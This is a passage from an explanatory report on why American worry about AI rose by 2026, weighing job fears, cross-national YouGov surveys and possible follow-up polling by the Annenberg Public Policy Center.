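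Fear for jobs is another possible cause. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways. Someone who has watched a colleague lose work to a chatbot may find it easier to believe that AI will take over everything else. Fear of superintelligence could also make people fear for jobs, because someone who fears it will probably expect it to be able to do office work.

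Worry about one's own job, however, has hardly changed, so it is unlikely to explain much of the rise. According to YouGov, 35 percent of American workers were concerned in July 2023 about AI costing them their job or some of their hours, and 36 percent were in April 2026. People worry more about other people's jobs. In the April survey, 64 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the total number of jobs in the country, but only 41 percent of workers expected it to reduce the number in their own industry. The 2026 rise in worry that Pew describes may therefore be about the economy as a whole.

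Surveys from outside the United States could help test how much American parties influence opinion on AI. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed the September warnings, suggests that worry rose in Britain. British voters have no reason to take sides between Trump and Sanders, so a rise there is more likely to reflect the warnings or the break-in than party loyalty. The evidence is weak, because Britons also follow American politics and other events in Britain could have raised worry. The Swedish and 15-country surveys of 2026 measured opinion only once, so neither can show a trend.

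Pollsters could still narrow down the possible causes of any change in opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research centre that surveys a random sample of Americans, asked the same core questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July, with about 1,300 people each time. A third survey could measure how far opinion had moved since early summer and ask what people had heard about. If those who knew of Coxon's resignation but not of the break-in had become more worried, the warnings would be the likelier cause. But people who follow such news differ from those who don't, and the centre could allow for that only by questioning the same people each time.
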